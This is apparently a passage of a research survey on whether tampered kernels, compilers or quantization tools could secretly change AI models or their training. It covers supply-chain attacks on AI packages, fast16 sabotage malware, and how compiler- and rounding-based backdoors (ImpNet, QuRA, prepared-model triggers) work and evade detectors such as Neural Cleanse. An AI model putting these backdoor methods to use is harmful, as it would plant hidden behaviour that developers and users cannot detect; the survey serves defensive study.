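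The usual way to check a suspicious result is to run the calculation again on another computer. fast16 copied itself to other Windows machines on the same local network, using ordinary file sharing and weak or default administrator passwords. SentinelOne concludes that fast16's makers wanted computers across a whole site to produce the same wrong answers, so that repeating a calculation on a second machine would not reveal the error. fast16 was not built to spread beyond the site, and it normally did not install itself on a computer where it found traces of any of 18 security products.

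Every machine in an AI cluster starts from the same software image, so an attacker would not need a worm to spread an altered library. If the image contained one, engineers could repeat a training step on a second machine and get the same wrong answer, bit for bit.

A physical experiment could also have exposed the error. Albright thinks the target was Iran's nuclear weapons programme, though North Korea and possibly Syria cannot be ruled out. Albright also believes Iran's work at the time had shrunk to computer simulations without physical tests. If so, the engineers had nothing outside their computers to compare the results with. Engineers who train a large model are in a somewhat similar position, since nobody knows in advance what its final weights should be.

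### Twenty years without an explanation

The name fast16 became public in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. One file listed drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on how to react. For fast16 the advice was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Zetter Zero Day takes this as a sign that the United States or an ally made the malware, and that someone had used it.

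In October of that year, somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. Nearly a decade later, only one of those programs flagged it as malicious, and with limited confidence. A SentinelOne researcher found the sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose, and the company's analysts did so only after using AI.

It is still unclear whether any victim discovered fast16 or how much it delayed anyone's work. Symantec does not know whether a modern version exists. Somebody built fast16 and probably used it, but the evidence for its effect is indirect.

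The makers also needed unusual knowledge. They had to understand the simulation programs, the compiler used to build them and the physics of compressed uranium well enough to know which numbers to change. Tampering with AI training would require different expertise. The operations are fewer and better documented, but it is much harder to predict what a changed number will do to a model after thousands more training steps.

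### Special cases in honest software

fast16's 101 rules were malicious, but ordinary numerical software also recognises particular patterns and treats them differently, as when NVCC merges a multiplication and an addition or cuBLAS picks a kernel by matrix size.

A special case with no malicious purpose can look much like a planted one. The fault that Yang and colleagues found in cuBLAS cut some very long sums short, and a deliberate trigger tied to matrix size would look the same to someone who could see only inputs and outputs. Odd behavior by a closed library in a few rare cases is therefore worth explaining, but it isn't necessarily sabotage. To learn why the special case is there, an investigator would probably need the source code or the vendor's records.

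### Malicious code in AI packages

No one has publicly reported finding a kernel or compiler deliberately altered to change the results of AI training. But attackers have repeatedly slipped malicious code into packages that AI engineers install, and one of those packages contained a compiler.

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package named torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyTorch had its own package of that name, which supplied the Triton compiler to its nightly builds (daily test versions). The installation tool pip gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's own index, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package. According to PyTorch (2022), the package contained an extra program that ran when someone loaded Triton. The program sent system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home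 directory to an outside server. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

For those five days, the attacker controlled a package that turns PyTorch code into kernels. The attacker could have tried to change the kernels, but stole files instead.

Two years later, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker targeted a cache of saved files that the project's automatic build process reused. The malicious code therefore entered during the build, between the public source and the finished package. The project's normal publishing system then released the result with genuine records of where it came from. Those records helped investigators narrow down what had happened, but a user who checked them beforehand would have seen nothing wrong. The attacker released a second batch with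 an old access token, and those versions lacked the records. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the malicious versions mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines and were available for more than 12 hours.

At least four more attacks on AI packages followed in 2026. Two hit LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' language models in the same way. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the March attack to a campaign that had begun five days earlier with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, describe the October attack, whose malicious code stole credentials and could load more code from a remote server.

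The attack in April came closest to model training. It affected PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises the training loop, the code that repeats the training step. The maintainers' advisory, which appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), says that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that seemed to collect credentials. The maintainers were still investigating how the code had got in when they last updated the advisory in May.

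In November, attackers compromised agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that the two malicious versions came from the legitimate publisher's account, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package. It searched the machine for passwords and keys and requested new access tokens for cloud services. Code that runs before the training script could, in principle, also interfere with the libraries the script loads.

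None of these reports describes altered arithmetic. A thief can easily use or sell credentials and computing time, but gains little from making someone's model slightly worse. Someone who tampered with training would more likely be a competitor, a state or a person with a grievance.

### The ByteDance accusation

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has accused a former intern of sabotaging the training of its models. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, describe an internal memo alleging that the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, deliberately tampered with code in June and July 2024, and seriously disrupted model training in a research project. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology.

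The damage was rumoured to involve more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", and the intern did not immediately reply to Reuters (Mo and Goh, 2024). The account therefore comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it concerns changes to code in general, with no mention of a kernel or compiler. If it is accurate, an intern had enough access to interfere with training more than once.

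The known attacks on AI software all had visible effects. Stolen data has to travel to an outside server, mining takes up processor time, and the intern's alleged changes disrupted training. A kernel that returned slightly biased gradients need not do any of this, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

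## Can compilation add hidden behaviour to a finished model?

Researchers have built machine learning software in the laboratory that secretly changes what a model does, but nobody has reported finding such software in use. Most of these experiments tamper with finished models, at the stage after training when developers often compile or compress them to run faster.

### A compiler that adds a trigger detector

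In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning models. Their version translated each model correctly but added a small calculation that checked the input for a secret pattern. The compiled model returned its normal output unless the pattern was present, in which case it returned an output chosen by the attacker.

For text, the pattern was the spacing between repetitions of a common word. In one demonstration, a filter for harmful text flagged a violent passage but let through a similar one in which the word "and" appeared at the right distances. Seven distances of up to nine places each allow 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns, and the researchers found no match for theirs in all of Wikipedia. For pictures, the pattern was a set of invisible colour changes in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. There are 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, far too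 many to try.

The backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on normal inputs. Both results follow almost directly from the design, because the original calculation is still there and its answer passes through unchanged unless the pattern appears.

Inspecting the training data or the weights cannot reveal this backdoor, because the altered compiler adds it as a set of instructions when it compiles the model. The attacker poisons no training examples and leaves the developer's trained weights unchanged. Retraining the model doesn't remove the backdoor, because the compiler will add it again. Thompson's compiler likewise inserted a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. Tests of the compiled model could expose the backdoor in principle, but a tester would have to find the trigger pattern by chance.

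The compiled program contains traces of the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with a tool that turns machine code back into readable code. The backdoor had added three functions and about 600 lines to a 12,000-line part of a much larger program. The functions had revealing names, but an attacker who distributes compiled models could remove them. Clifford and colleagues consider searching for such traces hopeless in general unless the investigator already knows how the attack works. That may be too pessimistic for an investigator with a clean copy of the same compiler, who could compile the model again and compare the two programs.

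The attacker must control the compiler, or the part of it that handles one type of chip. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to get the backdoor to a victim: publish models that are already compiled, distribute an altered copy of the compiler, or contribute code to an open project with the backdoor hidden in it. Reviewing the source code helps only against the third. Slight random noise in the input would disable this version of the picture trigger, because it depends on exact pixel values, but a sturdier pattern might still work.

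### An honest compiler and a prepared model

Chen and colleagues altered the model and left the compiler unchanged. In their scenario, an attacker publishes an image classifier on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. A developer downloads it, tests it and compiles it with an official compiler. A small patch in the corner of a picture has no effect on the model's answer before compilation, but afterwards the model gives almost any picture with that patch the label the attacker chose.

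The attack exploits the small rounding differences caused when a compiler rearranges or fuses operations. In preliminary tests on three normal models, compilation changed the outputs by less than a millionth, and all the test pictures kept their labels. To turn such a small change into a different label, the attacker uses an activation function, a part of the network that can block signals below a threshold and let through those above it.

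Suppose a picture with the patch gives some neuron the value 7 before compilation and 7.0000005 afterwards. If the attacker has set the threshold at 7, the neuron passes on nothing in the original model and a tiny signal in the compiled one. The attacker has retrained the later layers to output the target label when they receive that signal. Pictures without the patch leave the neuron below the threshold in both versions, so the model classifies them normally.

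Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers (torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Before compilation, the patch produced the target label about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it succeeded 96.6% to 100% of the time in their detailed results, which they summarise as 100%. The compiled and uncompiled versions of each model agreed on at least 99.9% of normal pictures. The preparation lowered some models' accuracy by up to about three percentage points, but a developer who downloads such a model has no clean version to compare it with.

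Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the prepared models scores similar to those of clean models. Chen and colleagues ran the detectors only before compilation, when the backdoor was inactive. The result shows that scanning the original model is not enough, but not how well the detectors would work on the compiled model. Some would be hard to use there because they need gradients, and compilers usually remove the code that computes them.

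The attack depends on the details of the arithmetic. When a model was prepared for one compiler and chip, the backdoor sometimes worked with others too. The attacker could also deliberately limit the backdoor to one combination of compiler and hardware. One model gave the target label 99.8% of the time when torch.compile compiled it for the GPU, but only at chance level in the other five combinations. Retraining on clean data weakened the backdoor without fully removing it. On two models with ten possible labels, its success rate fell from 100% to 24% and 18%, compared with about 10% for a clean model.

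### Near-ties between two answers

A classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. Let a be the highest score and b the second highest. If compilation changes them by eₐ and e_b, the second label overtakes the first when

e_b − eₐ > a − b

Even a tiny rounding difference can therefore change the answer if the gap between the two scores is smaller. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, by Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, gives an example with pictures of clothing. For one picture, two Intel chips computed a confidence of 0.98742348 for "shirt" and an AMD chip computed 0.98742346, which made no practical difference. For another, the answer was "shirt" on the Intel chips, with a confidence of 0.50000011, but "coat" on the AMD chip, with 0.49999996.

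Such near-ties are rare in normal data. If the gaps between the top two scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, and compilation changed each score by at most a millionth, at most one picture in five million could change its label. Random tests would almost certainly miss these pictures. But someone with access to the weights can search for near-ties by using the model's gradients to alter a picture and close the gap.

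Chen and colleagues tested 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which nobody had prepared for the attack. One had more than 220 million downloads. The researchers altered pictures until a model's top two scores were nearly equal, then checked whether torch.compile changed the label. Next, they replaced as many pixel values as they could with random ones while the label still changed at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining pixel values a natural trigger, and 31 of the 100 models had one.

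"Trigger" is too strong a word for these patterns, because they took up a large part of the picture and nobody had planted them. They are better evidence that near-ties are easy to find than that popular models contain backdoors.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness when two computers use different kernel libraries. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) looked for pictures that one model would classify differently depending on the library, and called them Chimera examples. The attacker doesn't alter the model or the software, but has to know both and be able to supply the input. The search adjusts a picture to favour one label when the model runs with the first library and another label when it runs with the second, which brings the two labels close to a tie. The pictures had to be ordinary 8-bit images, so the attacker could not change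 a pixel by as little as a millionth.

They tested every pair among six libraries. Five run on ordinary processors (OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL and Apple Accelerate), and the sixth, cuBLAS, runs on an NVIDIA GPU. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

| Pictures | Network | Two processor libraries | cuBLAS and a processor library |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | Two fully connected layers | 16–22% | 17–24% |
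| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | Convolutional | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | Large, convolutional | 27–44% | 100% |

The high figures for cuBLAS probably come more from convolution than from matrix multiplication. Möller and colleagues found that the CPU libraries all seemed to share PyTorch's standard code for convolutions, while the GPU used separate code. In the clothing network, which has no convolutions, cuBLAS differed from the other libraries about as much as they differed from each other.

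Most Chimera examples lay in small regions of similar inputs that also produced conflicting labels. Adding a little secret noise to each picture was enough to move it out of its region. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate for library pairs that included cuBLAS from 95% to zero without reducing the model's accuracy.

### Different chips and language models

An attacker who can alter an image classifier's weights can make its label for a picture depend on the GPU, without altering the picture. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) changed classifiers so that a chosen picture was nearly tied between two labels, then adjusted the weights further until two NVIDIA GPUs gave it different labels. Across five GPUs, this worked in about 94% or more of attempts for almost every pair. The exception was one model on an A100 and a virtual slice of an A100,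 which gave identical bits. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. However, each picture needed its own near-tie, and the method became ineffective with more than four pictures at once.

One cause of these differences is the rule that picks a kernel. In one multiplication whose exact answer is 1, an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the software had picked a different kernel for each chip. Someone who controlled a closed library's selection rule could, in principle, switch a backdoor of this kind on or off without changing any kernel, but they would still need a model prepared for those kernels.

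*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the prepared-model attack to four language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The models had to choose between two answers in tasks such as judging whether a medical treatment was safe. After torch.compile generated new kernels, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on average. Before compilation, the models answered correctly in about 93% of cases with the trigger present, so the backdoor was less well hidden than in the image classifiers. The trigger was a set of numbers added after the model had turned the text into vectors, and it might not match any words a user could type.

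The attack worked less well with CUDAGraphs, a mode that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it. Wang and colleagues report an average of 74% for that mode, but the results in their table average about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They did not test larger models.

### Rounding weights up or down

Compression gives an attacker larger errors to work with than compilation does. Developers often compress a finished model by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2 or 0.3. The simplest method picks the nearer value, but some tools choose between the two in other ways to preserve accuracy.

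*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QuRA, a backdoor planted by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. The attacker tampers with the rounding code in a compression tool, or runs a dishonest compression service. The victim supplies a clean, fully trained model and a small set of unlabelled examples, which such tools normally ask for. The altered code picks a trigger and works out which rounding directions favour the attacker's label when the trigger is present. It locks in those that do little harm to normal accuracy, then rounds the remaining weights to make up for the accuracy lost.

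The altered tool still rounds every weight to one of its two neighbouring values. Normal rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel. The altered tool chooses which way to round each weight so that the errors add up for inputs with the trigger and mostly cancel for the rest. Over several layers, the combined error becomes large enough to change the answer.

At 4 bits, QuRA had a 100% success rate on one image classifier, and the model's accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than after normal compression. Success rates across the image classifiers ranged from 78% to 100%. Results were similar for the language model BERT on six classification tasks.

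The results at 8 bits were uneven, because the steps between permitted values are about 17 times smaller, which leaves less room for manipulation. One image classifier gave the attacker's label for only 35% of the pictures with the trigger. On a harder set of pictures, the same type of classifier did so for 95%, but its normal accuracy fell from 53% to 20%, which any basic test would reveal. The attack still worked almost perfectly on a vision transformer, a newer type of image model.

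Neural Cleanse flagged seven of nine image classifiers with the basic backdoor, but none after the researchers changed how the attack chose its trigger. They suggest that a developer who keeps the original weights could compare them with the compressed ones and look for suspicious rounding. This check is useful, but a weight rounded to the farther of its two neighbouring values isn't proof of tampering, since legitimate tools may also round that way.

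### What carries over to training

None of these experiments tampered with the kernels that compute gradients during training. Clifford and colleagues note that their diagram of the machine learning process leaves out compilation for training, "which also has attack vectors", but they did not test any.

ImpNet and QuRA come closest to a tampered kernel library, because both alter a tool that other people use. But each altered tool had more information than a matrix kernel normally gets. The compiler in ImpNet had access to the whole model, so it could connect its detector directly to the output. The QuRA code could run the model on examples and calculate which changes favoured a chosen label. A multiplication kernel in cuBLAS receives two matrices and no description of what they represent. A graph compiler such as XLA is a more promising place for this kind of attack, since it can process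 a complete training step.

The prepared-model attacks require someone to have already set the weights. That is plausible when a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model, but a new model starts with random weights that change at every training step. The attacker would have to keep a neuron or an answer close to its threshold through all those changes. The effect of retraining in Chen and colleagues' tests suggests this would be difficult.

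A flipped label is also a much smaller effect than a learned disposition, such as a tendency to write insecure code. A learned disposition is stored in the weights, affects many different inputs and remains after the developer replaces the tampered library, whereas a label can flip because one number crosses a threshold, and it flips back when the developer changes the software. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a compiled model began its reply to a hacking request by agreeing, while the uncompiled one began with a refusal. But the uncompiled model then offered a strategy too, so the compiler changed the opening words more than the willingness to help.

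Finished models can affect training when they generate or grade the data. In a common arrangement, one model writes answers, another scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If tampered software changes a score, the training step will correctly compute a gradient from the wrong score, so checking the backward pass would not reveal the tampering.

Ordinary near-ties should do little harm here, because they are rare and the wrong verdicts would probably not consistently favour one kind of answer. A detector like ImpNet's in the grading model would be more dangerous, because it could make that model give high marks to every answer containing its pattern, and training would then reinforce the pattern. But the model in training would first have to produce the pattern, and it would almost never produce one as rare as ImpNet's by chance. The attacker would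 need a more common pattern, which testers would also be more likely to encounter. None of the experiments described here tried this attack.

Generated answers and their scores are also easier to check than gradients. Developers can save them, read a sample, and score that sample again with an uncompiled copy of the grader. Wang and colleagues recommend similarly comparing models in use with the version the developer originally tested. For a grader, a few changed verdicts among near-ties would be normal, but a change from a clear failure to a clear pass would need an explanation.

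## Can errors as small as rounding change the result of training?

A kernel used in training runs at every step, and each step starts from the weights the last one produced. An error too small to matter in a single step may therefore add up over a long run, unless the errors from different steps cancel out.

### Noise and bias

Suppose that numerical error moves a weight a little in each training step, up as often as down, by a typical amount s. The squares of independent moves add up, to about Ts² after T steps, so the typical total is the square root of that, s√T. Now suppose that each move also contains a small constant part b, always in the same direction. The constant parts add up to bT. The two totals are equal when

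bT = s√T, which means T = (s/b)²

If b is a hundredth of s, this takes 100², or 10,000, steps.

| Steps | Typical total from noise | Total from bias, with b = s/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 0.01s |
| 100 | 10s | s |
| 10,000 | 100s | 100s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000s | 10,000s |

The noise almost completely hides the bias in a single step, but after a million steps the bias has moved the weight ten times as far as the noise has.

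This model leaves out the corrections that training makes. If an error pushes a weight away from a good value, the loss rises and later gradients push the weight back. Suppose each step removes a fraction a of the displacement. The accumulated bias then levels off at b/a, where the correction cancels the bias added at each step, and the accumulated noise levels off at about s/√(2a). With b = s/100, the bias ends up larger than the noise only if training removes less than 0.02% of the displacement per step (a < 0.0002). Drift is therefore largest in weights that have little effect on the loss.

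The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters too. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Leaving out some details, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) do in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, each weight changes by

η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a kernel made every gradient 1% too small, m and √v would both shrink by 1% and the update would hardly change. But Adam can amplify a constant added to the gradient. For a weight whose true gradient is zero, m and √v would both equal the size of the error, so the weight would move by the full learning rate in every step, even if the error was minute (as long as it was well above ε).

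### The flash attention failure

Flash attention is a widely used kernel that computes attention in blocks to save memory. For more than two years, people who used it to train GPT-2, an early language model, in BF16 reported that the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced the failure to rounding errors that were biased in one direction.

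The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on web text with AdamW, using four NVIDIA A100 GPUs and 524,288 tokens (pieces of text) per step. The forward pass ran in BF16 and the backward pass in FP32. To rule out the data as a cause, they recorded the order of the batches in a run that had failed and replayed it in every later experiment.

Attention gives other tokens scores for their relevance to the current one, converts the scores to weights, and uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors into the attention output, O. The kernel first computes each weight as exp(score − highest score), adds up the weighted value vectors, and divides by the total weight at the end. Before the division, the highest-scoring token therefore has a weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both have a weight of 1, and the kernel adds their value vectors unchanged.

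In some positions of O, nearly all the values were negative. Adding two negative BF16 numbers of similar size can give a sum that needs one more bit than BF16 has. When that bit is 1, the sum lies halfway between two BF16 numbers, and small contributions from other tokens make it round to the more negative one. When the bit is 0, the error is in the other direction and usually much smaller. In one of Qiu and Yao's examples, the exact sum was −4.70399 and the kernel correctly rounded it to the nearest BF16 number, −4.71875. An error five times as large would pass PyTorch's default BF16 test.

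The backward pass uses O again. If dO is the gradient of the loss with respect to O, the kernel computes

δ = rowsum(dO ∘ O)

which means that it multiplies each entry of O by the matching entry of dO and adds up the products for each token. In the positions where O was too negative, dO tended to be negative as well. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so δ came out too high.

An error in δ changes the gradient of the query weights, which help to compute the attention scores. Call the error for token number t eₜ. Each token adds eₜ times some matrix to the gradient's error. If those matrices had been unrelated, the errors would have pointed in many directions and largely cancelled. But Qiu and Yao found that they looked alike across tokens and training steps, so that

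error in the gradient ≈ constant × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) × R

Here R is the pattern that the matrices share, a low-rank matrix whose rows are combinations of only a few basic rows. From step 6,580 to step 6,680, the sum of the errors in δ was consistently positive, so each step pushed the query weights in much the same direction. The weights grew, the numbers passing through the network grew with them, and the loss exploded.

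The bias could build up both over the tokens in a step and over the steps. If every token's error had the same bias, in the same direction and a hundredth the size of its noise, the total bias would exceed the total noise after 10,000 tokens, or about a fiftieth of one training step.

To find the cause, Qiu and Yao changed one part of the calculation at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence at once instead of in blocks | Collapsed |
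| Use flash attention in layer 2 only | Collapsed |
| Use standard attention in layer 2 and flash attention elsewhere | Stable |
| Compute δ with a different but mathematically equivalent formula | Stable |
| Compute O in FP32 and everything else as before | Stable |
| Compute O in FP32 for only six attention heads (parallel parts of the layer) | Stable |
| Compute only the product of shares and values in FP32 | Stable |

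These swaps locate the fault precisely, but they don't prove that the direction of the errors was the problem, because FP32 removes nearly all the rounding error, biased or not. The fix is better evidence, because the kernel still rounds to BF16 but its errors are no longer mostly in one direction. When several scores tie for the highest, the modified kernel changes the number it subtracts from every score, so that every share is below 1 before the division. In exact arithmetic the output would be identical, because the final division cancels the change. With this fix, GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps with each of two optimisers, and a larger version did so for 100,000 steps. According to Qiu and Yao, subtracting a small fixed number would not have worked, because it would have created a new one-sided error in the shares.

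A difference in rounding alone between two versions of a kernel can therefore determine whether a model trains at all. Qiu and Yao saw the collapse on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. But they studied one failure in one family of models, and finding similar patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B does not show that it would fail too.

This error arose by accident in open-source code, and it went unexplained for years even though anyone could read the kernel. It made the loss explode, which is about the most visible failure training can have, and the model learned no hidden behaviour from it.

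### Larger errors that did less harm

A case from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, shows more directly that the direction of errors matters separately from their size. The optimiser usually keeps the weights in FP32, and a separate program writes the answers using a copy rounded to BF16. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, point out that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight usually disappears when the weight is rounded to the nearest BF16 number. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copy's weights changed at each step. The copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser's weights because rounding held each weight back in the same direction step after step.

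Gao and Gao replaced this rule with random rounding. A weight a quarter of the way from one BF16 number to the next is rounded up a quarter of the time and down otherwise. A single error can be as large as a full rounding step, twice the previous maximum, but the errors average to zero. Random rounding scored more than a point higher in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, about the same in six and lower in one. The average gain was 6.1 points.

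The method also computed the loss with the same rounded copy that had generated the answers. This made little difference on its own, but random rounding without it made training collapse in several tests, so unbiased errors aren't always harmless either.

A compiler can cause a similar collapse. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, used one program to write answers and another to train on them. Training was stable when both programs or neither used compiled code. When only one did, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The compiler had fused some operations and kept their intermediate results in FP32, whereas separate kernels would have rounded them to BF16.

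They then changed where the training program rounds, to match the other program. Doing this only for the calculation that encodes token positions was enough to prevent the collapse in four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. Yet it reduced the numerical disagreement between the programs by only 3%, 9% and 22% in the three models they measured, so the total disagreement was evidently a poor predictor of collapse. A more general remedy is a finer number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) blames such mismatches on BF16's low precision and recommends FP16 instead.

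### Faulty chips

More evidence comes from defective chips, which sometimes return wrong numbers without warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Google estimated that it affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. These errors are usually rarer than rounding errors, but individual ones can be far larger.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests with a healthy one. Both machines in each pair trained the same model, using software that gives bit-identical results on any two healthy machines. Some individual values were wrong by a factor of more than 100. But when both machines started each step from the same weights, the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size, and on most machines it stayed below 2%.

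When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy machines, while the training loss stayed almost identical. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, although some machines produced far more errors than others. The researchers conclude that the errors mainly triggered the drift, and that the training process then drove the models further apart.

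They also fine-tuned an already trained model, Mistral 7B, on sets of questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one set, however, the loss on one faulty machine jumped suddenly near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong. On other machines, the loss jumped similarly but earlier in training, and their models recovered.

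Simulated faults allow more control. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models. Flipping a bit in the exponent could raise the loss or stop the training, while flipping the sign bit or a bit in the digits had no noticeable effect over 1,000 steps. This is reassuring about occasional random errors, but it is weak evidence about errors that push consistently in one direction, since flipping a digit raises some numbers and lowers others. The frequency of errors also made a large difference. With one damaging exponent fault, the final loss was 7.38 when the fault occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred, and 4.30 at one in a thousand, the same as without faults.

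In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated lasting defects in NVIDIA's H100 chip and trained GPT-2 models 7,664 times. Depending on the number format, between 57% and 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Some of the others crashed or ended up visibly worse. In a pattern they call gradual drift, small systematic errors in the backward pass moved the weights steadily away from those of a clean run while the loss looked normal. In the only test of such models on other tasks, they were less accurate than clean ones. Of these results, gradual drift is the closest to what a biased kernel might do.

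Errors in the weight gradients themselves did little damage in these experiments. Tyagi and colleagues give two reasons: the optimiser smooths gradients over several steps, and training averages them over all the GPUs, only one of which was faulty. Neither effect would help much against an altered library. Smoothing doesn't remove a constant error, and averaging doesn't dilute the error if every GPU runs the same altered kernel.

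Errors that are hard to notice at first can do the most damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted values in different parts of two small language models. Errors in the value vectors caused large jumps in the loss, but later training steps without errors mostly repaired them. Errors in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention scores, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

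### How much normal runs differ

Two training runs normally differ even when nothing is wrong. Engineers usually choose the starting weights and the order of the data at random, and a number called the seed determines those choices. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-weight model five times with different seeds and found that the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the losses of runs of a smaller model that differed in one of these seeds were, on average, about 0.011 or more apart during training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained models of five sizes with nine new seeds each and found that training was generally very consistent, though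 a few runs were outliers.

Repeating a run with nothing deliberately changed gives a smaller spread, as the first row of the table shows.

| What differed | Effect on final loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Only uncontrolled randomness | At most 0.0005 between runs | Xia and colleagues |
| Seeds, 300-million-weight model | Standard deviation of 0.008 | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| Seeds, models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights | ±0.001 to ±0.002 | Altenbernd and colleagues |
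| Real faulty machines, training from scratch | Almost none | Ma and colleagues |
| Ten corrupted values at a time, 813 times | 0.017 to 0.023 higher | Xia and colleagues |
| Exponent faults about every 100 steps | 0.08 to 0.12 higher | Altenbernd and colleagues |

The rows come from different models and datasets, so only the rough sizes are comparable. The effects of the simulated faults in the last two rows clearly exceed the normal spread, but Altenbernd and colleagues made these faults far more frequent than real ones as a stress test. In training from scratch, the loss on the real faulty machines did not stand out. In most cases after fine-tuning, the faulty machines' models disagreed with the healthy machine's model no more than a model trained with a different seed did. On one set of mathematics questions, the faulty machines that changed any answers changed about 35% to 42% of them,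 while a new seed changed 57%.

The 1% threshold in Tyagi and colleagues' experiments, which corresponds to a change of about 0.01 in loss, also came from the differences between clean runs. A tampered kernel that raised the loss by less than this would be hard to tell from an unlucky seed by the final loss alone.

The weights are an even poorer sign of harm, because almost any change to training can lead to different weights. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes two training runs that were identical except that one started with a single weight changed by the smallest amount FP32 allows. After a few passes through the data, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Over full training runs, such a change produced about as much variation between models as other sources of randomness did. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly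 Effect*, likewise found that changing one weight early in training reliably made two runs diverge, even with everything else held fixed, but that the same change later in training did not.

A rounding error can easily change which model training produces, but so can a new seed, and the new model is usually about as good as the old one. The flash attention failure supports the stronger claim that errors from correct rounding can ruin a run if they are biased one way and the model makes them add up in a shared direction. Nobody chose the errors' effect on the model in any of these cases, so the experiments did not test whether someone could use such errors to steer training towards a chosen behaviour.

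## Could an altered kernel teach a model a chosen behaviour?

Someone who tampers with a training kernel might want to make the model worse, shift a general tendency (such as how readily a filter lets spam through), or plant a backdoor that responds to a specific trigger. Making a model worse takes very little knowledge of it, shifting a tendency takes more, and planting a backdoor takes the most. A search of arXiv for papers since 2025 found no experiment that planted a chosen behaviour through a kernel whose errors were as small as rounding errors. The evidence therefore comes from attackers who had more access than a kernel provides or who introduced much larger errors.

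### Making training worse

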